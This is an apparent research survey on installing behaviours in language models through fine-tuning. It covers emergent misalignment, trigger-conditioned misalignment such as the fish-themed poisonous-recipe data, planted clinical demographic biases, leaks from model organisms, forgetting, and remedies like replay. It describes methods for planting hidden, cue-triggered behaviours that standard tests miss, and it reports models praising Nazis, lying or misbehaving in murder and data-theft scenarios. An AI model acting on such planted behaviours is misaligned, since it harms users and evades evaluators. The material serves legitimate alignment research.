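OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a mostly negative result in March 2026. It compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing the aligned action, a second trained on the same number about AIs choosing the misaligned action, and a third skipped this midtraining stage. Each document set contained about 340 million tokens. All three models then went through SFT and reinforcement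 learning on maths, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models ranked in the expected order. On more realistic chat tests, the aligned and misaligned documents usually gave similar results, and both did at least as well as no documents. On agentic tests, the three models' averages did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in any form may make the subject more prominent for the model, which would explain why stories about bad AIs sometimes helped.

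The studies differ too much for OpenAI's result to contradict Anthropic's directly. Anthropic's documents describe one named character in detail, while OpenAI's describe many fictional AIs in similar situations. In some of its experiments, Anthropic also followed the documents with training that supported the same character, whereas OpenAI deliberately left such training out.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence that the later training is decisive. Its models choose which ship to send on a trading run. One group first read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both groups then trained on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. In tests of GLM-4.5-Air, the largest model, on cases where the motives conflict, the first group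 followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The documents had determined how the models generalised from the ambiguous examples.

That effect weakened when Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that clearly favoured the other motive. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the first group, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the second. In conversation, the first group still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking about its values would not have revealed the change.

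A further experiment tested transfer to rules covered only in the charter documents. The fine-tuning examples now required five of the seven rules. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after reading the charter documents, compared with 19% after reading unrelated documents. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents and left only descriptions. The charter documents had only about a quarter as much effect on a different Gemma model trained with reinforcement learning instead of demonstrations, and with no written reasoning.

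Documents therefore seem most useful as a supplement to demonstrations. They can guide which rule the model learns when the demonstrations fit several, but they don't reliably replace demonstrations of the cases that matter. They also do little to protect the intended rule if even a small part of the later data supports a different one.

### Spread into other behaviours

The best-known case of unwanted spread is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave much more widely. Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they trained models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

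This differs from leakage because the model does other harmful things that were absent from the data, rather than writing insecure code in the wrong place. A control test that looks only for the target behaviour would miss them.

According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, a model can learn to behave badly only on the training task, but behaving badly everywhere is a more stable and more efficient solution, so ordinary training tends to find it. Experts failed to predict this result in a survey registered before the experiments.

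Emergent misalignment can come from reinforcement learning as well as from demonstrations. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) produced it by rewarding a model for incorrect answers. A reward carries far less information than a full demonstration, so the paper suggests that general misalignment may be easy to specify because the model already represents something like it.

Training data that looks harmless can also cause emergent misalignment. *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment* found the effect in several models trained on unpopular tastes. Researchers now also use the term "weird generalization", from the title of a later paper by Betley, Cocola and colleagues. Developers who install a harmless behaviour could miss such effects, because they might not think to test a model with an odd taste in art for dishonesty. A leakage test also wouldn't show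 whether learning false facts about cake makes a model less truthful about other subjects.

Some reported rates of emergent misalignment are probably too high. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found that the rate depends heavily on the judge's instructions. A model trained on bad financial advice may simply give poor medical advice, and one trained on fiction may tell a story instead of answering the question. After discounting such responses, the post found only traces of emergent misalignment for those two datasets, and only on certain kinds of question.

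Good behaviour can spread too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios and found improvements on dozens of tests, including some on subjects not covered in training. This kind of training aims for such spread, though it would be a problem for a house rule.

### Misalignment that needs a cue

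Mixing in ordinary data is a natural way to keep a behaviour from spreading beyond its intended context. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) compared several defences, and only two worked well: adding safety data throughout training and applying a KL penalty for moving away from the original model. However, the penalty made it harder to learn tasks that required behaviour very different from the original model's, and larger amounts of safety data led to more incoherent answers.

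A model can do well on standard test questions and still be misaligned on other prompts. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, even models trained on 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time. When the same questions included an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, as in the code data, models trained on 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1. Some misalignment remained with 5% insecure code.

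A second dataset from Dubiński and colleagues contained recipes with a poisonous ingredient for dishes that included fish, and normal recipes for other dishes as contrast examples. With 20% poisonous recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it still gave some when the prompt involved fishing or the sea. The rate was 4.3% when the user asked for a way to make quick money in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

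The normal recipes confined the bad behaviour to topics connected with the sea, but within those topics it extended beyond recipes and took forms other than poisoning food. Contrast examples teach the model to notice the trigger, but they don't limit what it learns to do when the trigger is present. A developer would also need examples that contain the trigger and still call for normal behaviour, such as ordinary questions about fishing.

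Inoculation prompting tries to stop an unwanted behaviour from spreading by adding an instruction to the training prompt that makes the behaviour acceptable, such as permission to cheat on a coding task. The developer leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Training on the responses then puts less pressure on the model to become dishonest in general, because the instruction already accounts for them. Prompt distillation does the reverse, leaving the instruction out during training.

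Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation prompting on three datasets: insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. It prevented misalignment on standard questions in all three cases. But the inoculation instruction itself still triggered misalignment, and so did innocent instructions with a similar form, sometimes even when they meant the opposite. Having the model write its own training responses or including reasoning in the data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. After further training on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, a coding cue could still bring out misalignment.

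These experiments mostly use plainly harmful data, with cues chosen to resemble it. Little research has tested whether harmless habits leave similar hidden effects. But a developer can easily check for them by repeating the standard safety questions with features copied from the training data, such as its system prompt, formatting or subject, and seeing whether the answers change.

### Comparing the installation methods

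In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of how far the effects of demonstrations and preference tuning spread beyond the training tasks. They trained models on harmless maths, engineering, law and cybersecurity tasks with six different training objectives, keeping the data and adapter settings the same. They then measured how strongly the models endorsed statements associated with narcissism, manipulation and psychopathy.

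SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting all clearly increased this endorsement at the largest training sizes, 400,000 to 800,000 tokens. Neither SFT with a KL penalty nor ORPO, which combines a demonstration loss with a preference loss, changed it significantly at any size. On this evidence, choosing DPO over SFT does not by itself prevent spread.

The comparison is limited as evidence about installed behaviours. The data taught general skills, so there was no behaviour rate to match across methods. The rejected responses for DPO included unsafe answers, which gave DPO safety information that plain SFT lacked, but it still drifted. The DPO loss as Vennemeyer and colleagues write it also has no reference model, so the result may not apply exactly to standard DPO.

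We found no study that compares demonstration fine-tuning, follow-on preference tuning and integrated preference tuning on transfer to unfamiliar prompts or spread into other behaviours. The matched models from Szablewski and colleagues would be a good starting point for this comparison. The integrated runs would need particular care, because the experiments with insecure code suggest that heavy dilution can leave spread that standard questions fail to detect.

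## What else changes in the model?

Training a model to adopt a behaviour can make it worse at other tasks, even if the behaviour doesn't spread to contexts where it isn't wanted and the model doesn't start misbehaving in new ways. The model may lose some medical knowledge, follow instructions less exactly or stop before finishing an answer. In the available comparisons, DPO usually causes less of this damage than training on demonstrations. Nobody has fully explained the difference, but much of the damage from demonstrations depends on who or what wrote them.

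### The clinical-bias experiment

Wang and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They used adapters to plant their three demographic biases in Llama 3.1 8B, training on 1,500 synthetic cases with the trigger and 500 contrast cases for each bias. The training responses were multiple-choice answers without reasoning. The biased answer was clinically wrong in half of the trigger cases, to keep the model from ignoring the trigger, and correct in the other half, to limit the loss of medical accuracy.

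The researchers trained each bias into the model many times with different settings and kept only the runs that installed it. For age and race, the model had to choose the biased answer in at least 60% of trigger cases and at most 30% of contrast cases. For gender, it had to do so in at least 75% of trigger cases and at most 5% of contrast cases. The table shows average scores relative to the original model, where 1 means no loss. Medical accuracy was measured on 100 general medical questions.

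| Bias | Method | Successful runs | Medical accuracy | MMLU | Chat quality | Natural reasoning text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | SFT | 9 of 36 | 0.741 | 0.934 | 0.981 | 0.950 |
| Age | DPO | 8 of 36 | 0.875 | 0.966 | 0.987 | 0.970 |
| Race | SFT | 7 of 18 | 0.891 | 0.967 | 0.991 | 0.914 |
| Race | DPO | 14 of 18 | 0.988 | 0.982 | 0.991 | 0.953 |
| Gender | SFT | 8 of 18 | 0.791 | 0.964 | 0.990 | 0.942 |
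| Gender | DPO | 12 of 18 | 0.960 | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.963 |

DPO kept more medical accuracy than SFT for all three biases, by 0.134, 0.097 and 0.169. If the original model answered 70 of the 100 questions correctly, the average SFT model with the age bias would answer about 52 correctly and the average DPO model about 61. The differences on the other tests were much smaller. A developer who checked only chat quality would have noticed almost nothing.

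Leakage of the bias to patients without the trigger could explain some of the lost accuracy, but it probably isn't the main explanation, because the gap between the methods was largest for gender, where the limit on contrast cases was strictest.

The DPO runs were not standard DPO, however. Their loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w)$$

where the second term is the demonstration loss on the chosen answer, a safeguard against likelihood displacement. Without it, the average behaviour rate for race fell from 64.7% to 17.0%, and 70.3% of responses contained no readable answer. At higher learning rates, the models repeated one token endlessly or stopped after a few words. So plain DPO can do serious damage too, and the results in the table are for a mixture of the two losses.

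The SFT runs also used learning rates roughly ten times as high, because the two losses work well at different learning rates. The larger steps may explain part of the gap. *CapTrack* (2026) compared SFT and DPO under matched training conditions and still found that DPO caused substantially less loss of capability. But models trained under matched conditions can still learn different amounts, so DPO may have preserved more capability partly because it changed the models less overall.

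Wang and colleagues suspected that DPO's advantage came from its reference model, which discourages large changes. To test this, they added a KL penalty to SFT for moving away from the original model. The penalty changed medical accuracy by only +0.015, +0.002 and -0.009 for the three biases, whereas DPO's accuracy was about 0.09 to 0.12 higher than SFT's in the same test. It did make the age and race biases easier to install. These results don't support the idea that the reference model explains DPO's advantage, but each SFT average came from only one to three successful runs, so the test could have missed a small benefit.

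### Retraining released models

Wang and colleagues also retrained 80 model organisms from Pando, a public collection built on Google's gemma-2-2b-it. Each model follows a hidden rule when it answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether to buy a particular car. The released models, which had learned their rules through SFT, scored on average 85.7% of the original model's level on chat quality and 46.7% on natural reasoning text. The second score means a language model could tell their maths solutions from the original model's about 77% of the time.

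Retraining with DPO on the same rules significantly improved both scores and MMLU. A different team trained the DPO models, so the choice of loss may not be the only reason for the improvement. The released models in this comparison had learned to reply with only "yes" or "no", and when the researchers asked one to explain its decision, it gave no explanation. Training on very short answers can therefore harm a model's ability to discuss them.

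The same researchers tested 19 of the small OLMo models from Szablewski and colleagues, including some trained with integrated preference tuning, which the clinical and Pando experiments did not test. The DPO models again did better than the SFT models on knowledge and chat quality. The SFT models trained on demonstrations mixed with unrelated chat data lost chat quality and natural reasoning text, so adding ordinary data is not always a safe remedy.

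### An audit of public model organisms

Arcadia Alignment looked for damage in three public collections of trained models: AuditBench, the character models from *Open Character Training*, and a set of models with emergent misalignment. Besides the usual benchmarks, it measured preference coherence, a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently a model chooses between outcomes. Almost every trained model scored well below the model it was trained from, and none stayed close to it across the full set of tests.

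Some of the AuditBench models are based on Qwen3 14B, which normally reasons inside a marked thinking block before it answers. One of them, trained to defer to users, used the block correctly in 56% of responses, down from 100%. In the other responses, it sometimes filled the block with meaningless tokens or left out the markers. It could still reason effectively when the researchers forced it to open a thinking block.

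One of AuditBench's makers replied that they had deliberately trained these models without reasoning, in a chat format without thinking markers. They had also used Llama models, not Qwen, for their main results. This is a good explanation for the broken thinking blocks, but the models are still damaged. Another reader reported that full fine-tuning of Qwen3-32B on answers without reasoning had completely destroyed its ability to reason. Developers who install a behaviour in a reasoning model could easily make the same mistake, because most collections of example answers don't include reasoning.

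Arcadia also found that models mentioned their training material in unrelated answers. AuditBench's synthetic documents describe a fictional AI system called PRISM-4 and the fictional institute that built it. Of 18,584 completions from Qwen models trained on such documents, 15.2% mentioned one of them by name. This figure counts mentions of the names, not copied passages, and some of the prompts were about AI. In a sample of 300 completions that contained a name, the mention was unrelated to the prompt in 41%, which suggests that about 6% of all completions brought up the fictional material when the prompt didn't call for it. For example, when asked what inspired the author of an unnamed book, one model answered that it was PRISM-4's unusual way of communicating.

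About half of these irrelevant mentions also described the model's hidden behaviour as a documented fact. An independent research team replied that it had found similar leaks in many other public model organisms. Such leaks are a particular risk with synthetic documents, because every document repeats the same invented names and the model learns them along with the behaviour.

Other criticisms concerned the measurements. Arcadia counted worse prediction of ordinary web text as damage, but an assistant isn't supposed to continue web pages, so more assistant training could worsen this prediction without harming users. The same critic noted that the MMLU losses were small and that a model trained to be very good would naturally refuse slightly more requests. The critic still thought the preference measure might show a real effect, and was surprised that one of the "goodness" models had become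 worse at following instructions.

The audit can't show which installation method causes the damage, because the collections differ in their behaviours, models and training data, and the character models went through both DPO and SFT.

### Text written by another model

Unlike the audit, de la Fuente and Conmy's experiments with rewritten answers varied who wrote the training text. The table gives the trained models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The original model scored between 72.7% and 74.2%.

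| Who rewrote the answers | GPQA, animal welfare | GPQA, self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The student, Qwen3.5-4B | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4% | 57.1–60.4% |

Training on the student's own rewrites lowered scores by about 4 to 7 points, while training on rewrites from unrelated models lowered them by about 12 to 17. Rewrites from the larger Qwen model, which is much more capable than the student, lowered scores no more than the student's own did, so similarity to the student's writing seems to matter more than the teacher's skill.

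The experiment held the content of the answers constant but did not control for the strength of the installed trait. GPT-4.1's rewrites also produced the strongest traits, so some of the damage might come from the trait itself. The same researchers' work on Qwen3-32B suggests that the trait does not explain all of it. Training on answers written by Claude Opus cut that model's GPQA score from about 70% to 48%. Leaving the least likely 5% of tokens out of the loss raised the score to 63.3% and barely weakened the trait. A model can therefore acquire a strong trait without most of the damage, at least when it is trained with an adapter. With full fine-tuning, the same change raised the score only from 50.5% to 56.6%.

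Part of the lower score comes from unfinished answers. The fully fine-tuned model gave a final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with about 98% for the original. A higher length limit would not have helped much, because the trained model usually answered quickly when it did answer.

On the questions it finished, the trained model was less accurate than the original model. It got about 71% of them right ($0.505 / 0.71$), which is similar to the original model's accuracy on all the questions, but the ones it failed to finish were harder on average. So the training made the model both less able to reach an answer and less accurate when it did.

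Tests with short answers can miss this kind of damage. In the animal-welfare experiment, MMLU scores did not clearly differ between models trained on the student's rewrites and models trained on GPT-4.1's. De la Fuente and Conmy cite earlier work arguing that off-model data pushes a student into an unfamiliar style of reasoning. This would matter most in long solutions, where each step depends on the previous ones.

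*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern when it trained two models on the same demonstrations from Qwen3-32B. Gemma 3 12B got worse on many more tests than Qwen3 14B, which is from the same family as the teacher. The comparison is imperfect because the Gemma model had already been through instruction training and the Qwen model had not. The trained Qwen model even did better on GPQA than the models trained with reinforcement learning, so demonstrations from another model don't always do harm.

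*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect damage from style alone. It shows that, in a simple linear model, learning the style of the demonstrations can shift the boundary between right and wrong answers and disrupt earlier predictions, even if every demonstration is correct.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) attributes most forgetting to "confident conflicts", which are tokens in the demonstrations that differ from what the model predicted with near certainty. In a pilot experiment, excluding these tokens from the training loss largely preserved general ability. Style is one source of these conflicts, and false facts, such as the 450°F baking temperature, are another. Writing the demonstrations in the model's own style can't remove a conflict over a false fact, because the developer wants to install that fact.

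### Forgetting and distance from the original model

A model can lose earlier abilities when it is trained on something new, which researchers call forgetting. Much recent work on forgetting compares SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning, in which the model trains on answers it has just written. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on maths, science questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs between new and old skills. Reinforcement learning left the old skills almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar performance on the new tasks only by losing some of the old skills.

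They found that the best predictor of forgetting was

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi$ is the trained one and $\tau$ is the set of prompts for the new task. A curve based on this one number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting across the language models, and 96% in a small image classifier. In the classifier, the size of the change in the weights explained only 34–58%. The predictor is convenient for developers because it needs only prompts from the new task, so they don't have to test every old ability to get a warning.

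There is a simple reason why on-policy training stays close to the original model. OLMo 2 1B mentions submarines in 20.7% of its responses about military matters. Among all possible models that always mention them, the nearest one gives only those responses, in their original proportions. Its divergence from the original model is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln 0.207 \approx 1.6 \text{ nats}$$

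per response. Reinforcement learning tends towards this solution because it samples the model's own responses and strengthens the ones that earn a reward. Demonstrations by another author may mention submarines just as often but also differ in wording. If the wording adds an average of 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token response is another 20 nats away. (The formula reverses the direction of the divergence used as the predictor, but in the image classifier both directions predicted forgetting well.)

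The original model favours Italian food in 3.0% of its responses, which makes the minimum change 3.5 nats. Rarer behaviours need a larger change, however carefully the developer prepares the data.

SFT can also keep a model close to the original if the training examples are close to the original model's outputs. For the image classifier, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the set of correct labels nearest to the original model's predictions. A model trained on these labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. Like the result with the student's own rewrites, this suggests that the content of the training examples matters more than the use of SFT itself.

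Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found in *Retaining by Doing* that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but that training on a model's own text does not always prevent it. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow instructions using demonstrations from a larger Llama model, accuracy rose by 25.2 points on the target task but fell by an average of 27.8 points on other tasks, including two safety tests. With reinforcement learning, accuracy rose by 18.4 points on the target task and fell by an average of 3.4 points on the others.

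In a further experiment, SFT on correct answers written by the starting model still caused a lot of forgetting. There was little or no forgetting when the model instead wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the data. A likely reason is that the model changes during training, so its original answers gradually become less like what it would write now. This drift probably matters less in a brief run to install one behaviour than in a long run that teaches a new skill.

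Distance doesn't fully explain forgetting, however. Chen and colleagues found that the relationship between the two did not always hold in their experiments. In a small study, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared SFT with a method in which a teacher corrects the student's own text. By one measure, the two trained models had moved almost equally far from the original (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the SFT model kept 82.6% of its earlier ability and the other kept 95.2%.

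### Does this explain the advantage of DPO?

DPO only partly shares reinforcement learning's protection against forgetting. It normally uses a fixed set of responses, so it lacks reinforcement learning's main advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues tested SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model, and found that it caused roughly as much forgetting as SFT, so training on rejected responses is not enough to protect a model.

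The experiment with SimPO paired correct answers with incorrect ones from an outside model, so the two responses could differ in many ways. DPO on pairs with minimal differences should do less damage than training on demonstrations with the same text. This advantage is plausible for an installed behaviour, but the experiment did not test it.

Copying a foreign style also can't explain the clinical results, because the responses there contained only the answer to a multiple-choice question and gave SFT almost no style to copy. Many of those answers conflicted with the model's medical knowledge, but DPO training included the same conflicts and reduced accuracy less. DPO's smaller learning rate is one possible reason. The cause will remain unsettled until someone compares SFT and DPO on the same clinical data, with matched behaviour rates and similar movement away from the original model.

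### How much forgetting to expect

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) found much less forgetting than many earlier studies. The researchers compared nearly 30 models, most of them released by other developers, before and after additional training. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards, rather than comparing average scores.

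An average can hide these losses. If a model forgets the answers to 10% of the questions and learns the answers to another 10%, its score stays the same. Some of the changes are also just lucky guesses that turned into unlucky ones. For questions with $k$ options, the researchers estimate the share of these as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1-a_0}{k-1}\,(1-a_1)$$

where $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the scores before and after training. The fraction estimates how often the original model guessed correctly. With four options and a score of 80% both times, chance accounts for about 1.3%, which leaves 8.7% of real forgetting behind an unchanged score. The MMLU figures in the clinical experiment are averages too, so they show the smallest amount of forgetting that could have occurred, and the true amount may be higher.

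When developers trained an instruction-tuned model on a small reasoning dataset, forgetting was low (below 10% of questions). SFT and reinforcement learning had similar effects, and larger models forgot slightly less. These cases are the most relevant to installing a behaviour, which also uses little data and starts from a finished model. However, the sample is favourable because developers usually don't release models from runs that went badly. The training also taught reasoning, so it may have repaired some of the damage it caused.

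Results with larger datasets were mixed. Models trained narrowly on code forgot a lot, although some of the apparent forgetting was only a change in how they presented their answers. On a multiple-choice question with numeric options, a model might give the number instead of the letter the test asked for. It might also put its answer inside a Python program. Harmon and colleagues allowed for this by using a language model to judge the answers. A developer who sees a sudden drop on a benchmark should read some of the responses before concluding that the model has lost knowledge.

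The choice of training settings can also exaggerate forgetting. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that earlier studies often used one fixed recipe or chose the learning rate that gave the best results on the new task, without considering what the model lost. It tunes every method for both new-task performance and retention, and concludes that SFT forgets far less than people think. Tuning may not remove the whole difference between methods, since Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the best trade-offs from many settings and still found a difference. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the model didn't reach the same performance on the new task, even with more training.

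For the clinical biases too, the practical difference between SFT and DPO could be smaller than the difference between their averages. The table averages every run that installed the behaviour, including some with poor settings, whereas a developer would train several versions and keep the best one.

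## How can the side effects be reduced?

Developers can avoid much of the damage without giving up the behaviour. The best-tested remedy is to mix some of the model's own ordinary answers into the training data. Training more gently and scaling back the finished weights also help, and both require few resources. Most of the evidence comes from training on demonstrations, so it is less certain how well these remedies work with DPO.

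### Replay

In replay, the developer has the original model answer ordinary prompts unrelated to the target behaviour and adds the answers to the training data. The examples of the target behaviour shift the model away from its usual way of answering, and the replay examples counteract that shift.

De la Fuente and Conmy tried this on Qwen3-32B, which had lost much of its GPQA score when they trained it on Claude Opus's answers about impermanence. They shuffled 2,956 of Qwen's own answers, including its usual long reasoning, into 9,963 Opus examples. The table compares this with their other recipes, all using adapters. Misbehaviour is the average rate across the murder and data-theft scenarios, so a low figure means the training worked.

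| Training | GPQA | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 70% | 40–46% |
| Opus answers only | 48.0% | 2–3% |
| Opus answers with replay mixed in from the start | 68.7% | 4.0% |
| Opus answers first, replay afterwards | 71.2% | 41.0% |
| Qwen's own answers about impermanence | 60.6% | 12.1% |
| Opus answers without the least likely 5% of tokens | 63.3% | 4.3% |
| Opus answers without those tokens, plus replay | 65.7% | 14.0% |

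Mixing replay examples into training from the start restored nearly all of the lost score and kept almost all of the behaviour. Replay after the main training also restored the score, but misbehaviour returned to its original level. This is probably because in mixed training, the Opus examples keep reinforcing the behaviour while the replay examples preserve everything else. When replay comes last, nothing reinforces the behaviour, and every example comes from a model that never had it. The figures for replay after training come from a separate series of runs, so the size of the difference is approximate, but its direction is clear.

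The last row shows that combining remedies doesn't necessarily work better than using one. Leaving out unlikely tokens and adding replay each worked well alone, but together they weakened the behaviour and gave a slightly lower GPQA score than replay alone. Both weaken the training signal from the Opus answers, which may be why the model learned the behaviour less well when they were combined.

The examples also need the right format. The researchers switched Qwen3's thinking block on or off separately for each example, because using one setting for all of them can teach the model to leave the block empty. That lowers the GPQA score and weakens the behaviour.

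GPQA is only one test, and replay on general prompts may not protect reasoning on prompts close to the target behaviour. De la Fuente and Conmy didn't test whether it does. In a medical model with an installed medical habit, damage to reasoning on those prompts would matter most.

The quality of the model's own answers also matters. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on eight tasks in sequence, replaying a few examples from earlier tasks at each stage. The table shows the average number of points Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had lost on earlier tasks by the end. The percentages give the amount of replay relative to the training data.

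| Replayed answers | 1% replay | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers from the original datasets | 4.27 | 1.37 |
| The model's own highest-scoring answers | 2.29 | 0.65 |
| The model's own lowest-scoring answers | not tested | 3.47 |

Without replay the loss was 13.93 points, and even a little replay of any reasonable kind reduced it greatly. Replaying the model's own good answers worked best, but replaying its bad answers worked less well than replaying the reference answers, so developers should filter replay data. If there is no reference answer to score against, they can keep the answers with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. This worked about as well overall as scoring against reference answers, but on one of the maths tasks it kept wrong answers that had high probability.

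Developers can also replay the model's original post-training data if it is public. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a training mixture for Nemotron 3 Super, an open model, that combines some of the model's original data with new answers from the unmodified model.

### Mixing in general chat data

Public chat datasets are easier to use because nobody has to generate or filter new answers. Wang and colleagues tested this with their three clinical biases by adding one chat example from Dolci for every bias example. The scores below are again averages relative to the original model.

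| Bias | Method | Medical accuracy, no chat data | With chat data | Natural reasoning text, no chat data | With chat data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | SFT | 0.741 | 0.712 | 0.950 | 0.804 |
| Age | DPO | 0.875 | 0.935 | 0.970 | 0.884 |
| Race | SFT | 0.891 | 0.858 | 0.914 | 0.759 |
| Race | DPO | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.953 | 0.887 |
| Gender | SFT | 0.791 | 0.957 | 0.942 | 0.785 |
| Gender | DPO | 0.960 | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.935 |

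The chat data made the reasoning text less natural in all six comparisons, by between 0.028 and 0.157. The models had copied the formatting of the added text. Dolci's responses often use bullet lists, and the share of maths solutions with bullet lists rose from 1.5% in the original model to 11.1% in the DPO models trained with Dolci. UltraFeedback, which is terser, cut the average solution from 3.2 lines to 1.5. Models trained on Dolci alone, with no medical data, scored 0.855 with DPO and 0.813 with SFT, so the chat data was enough to cause the change.

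Chat data had a more favourable effect on medical accuracy, which rose for all three biases with DPO and rose sharply for gender with SFT. Accuracy fell slightly for age and race with SFT, but only three runs with chat data succeeded for each, so the falls may be noise. Chat data also made DPO more stable when used without the extra demonstration loss. For the race bias, it cut the share of responses with no readable answer from 70.3% to 15.0%.

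Wang and colleagues advise against mixing in chat data unless there is another reason to do so. This advice is sensible for a model organism that should pass as an ordinary model, but a company using DPO might reasonably accept a few more bullet lists in exchange for better medical accuracy.

Finding the right amount of chat data can take a lot of compute. *Finetune Once* (2025) notes that the best ratio of specialised to chat data tends to differ between subjects, so developers have to search for it again for each one. Trying every whole-number ratio from 1:1 to 1:5 means processing $2+3+4+5+6 = 20$ times as much text as the specialised dataset contains.

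### Who wrote the added text?

Replay and chat mixing both add ordinary examples, but replay preserved the model's abilities, while chat mixing changed its style. This is most likely because replay uses the model's own answers, which contain no unfamiliar style for it to learn. The Dolci responses used in chat mixing came from elsewhere, so training on them is more demonstration fine-tuning on text the model didn't write.

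De la Fuente and Conmy tested this by having Claude Sonnet answer the same 2,956 replay prompts. With Sonnet's answers in the mixture, the trained model scored 38.9% on GPQA and reached a final answer on 52.5% of the questions. With Qwen's answers, it scored 71.7% and reached a final answer on 99.0%. Both models kept the target behaviour, with misbehaviour at 1.0% and 1.5%. Adding general questions is therefore not enough by itself.

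Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, found a similar difference and a way around it. They trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured its general knowledge on three other tests. The total loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replay}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. They tried two versions of the replay loss. The first was ordinary next-token training on the replay text, and the second was a KL penalty for changing the model's predictions on that text.

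They also used two sources of replay text. One was the model itself, which wrote articles, stories and code when given only the marker that opens a document, and the other was pretraining text from OLMo 3. Ordinary training on the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay, but the KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting with either source. Next-token training teaches the model to reproduce the replay text, which does harm if the model didn't write it. The penalty only trains the model to keep its original predictions, so the source of the text matters much less.

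The two losses have the same gradient on average on text the model wrote itself, for the same reason that prompt distillation reduces a KL divergence. The penalty is less noisy because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of only the one in the text.

The reference answers in the eight-task experiment helped even though the model hadn't written them. The model had already trained on answers of the same kind, so they were probably no longer very different from what it would write itself. The same may be true of a model's original post-training data.

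The authorship explanation has not been proved for chat mixing. Nobody has repeated the clinical experiment with Llama's own answers to the Dolci prompts. The Qwen experiment didn't measure whether reasoning text stayed natural, and its comparison with Sonnet used one training run and one outside author. Replay is also more complicated for DPO, because each prompt needs two answers and a reason to prefer one of them.

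### Scaling back the finished weights

Weight interpolation reduces side effects after training. The developer averages the original weights with the trained ones:

$$W = (1-q)\,W_{\text{original}} + q\,W_{\text{trained}}$$

At $q = 1$ this is the fully trained model, and at $q = 0$ it is the original. An adapter adds $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to the original weights, where $A$ and $B$ are the trained matrices, $r$ is their rank (which sets the adapter's size) and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling setting. Substituting this gives

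$$W = W_{\text{original}} + q\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

so the developer only has to multiply $\alpha$ by $q$. The clinical adapters used $\alpha = 32$, and changing it to 25.6 gives $q = 0.8$. Trying another value requires new tests but no new training.

Wang and colleagues tested a range of $q$ values on a model with the age bias. The fully trained model chose the biased answer in 72% of trigger cases. The rate was no lower at $q = 0.8$ and fell below their 60% threshold only at $q = 0.6$ and lower. Relative to the original model's level, medical accuracy rose from 0.82 to as much as 0.97, and natural reasoning text from 0.91 to as much as 1.0. These are the best results across the whole range, including settings that weaken the behaviour too much, so the gain at full behaviour strength may be smaller.

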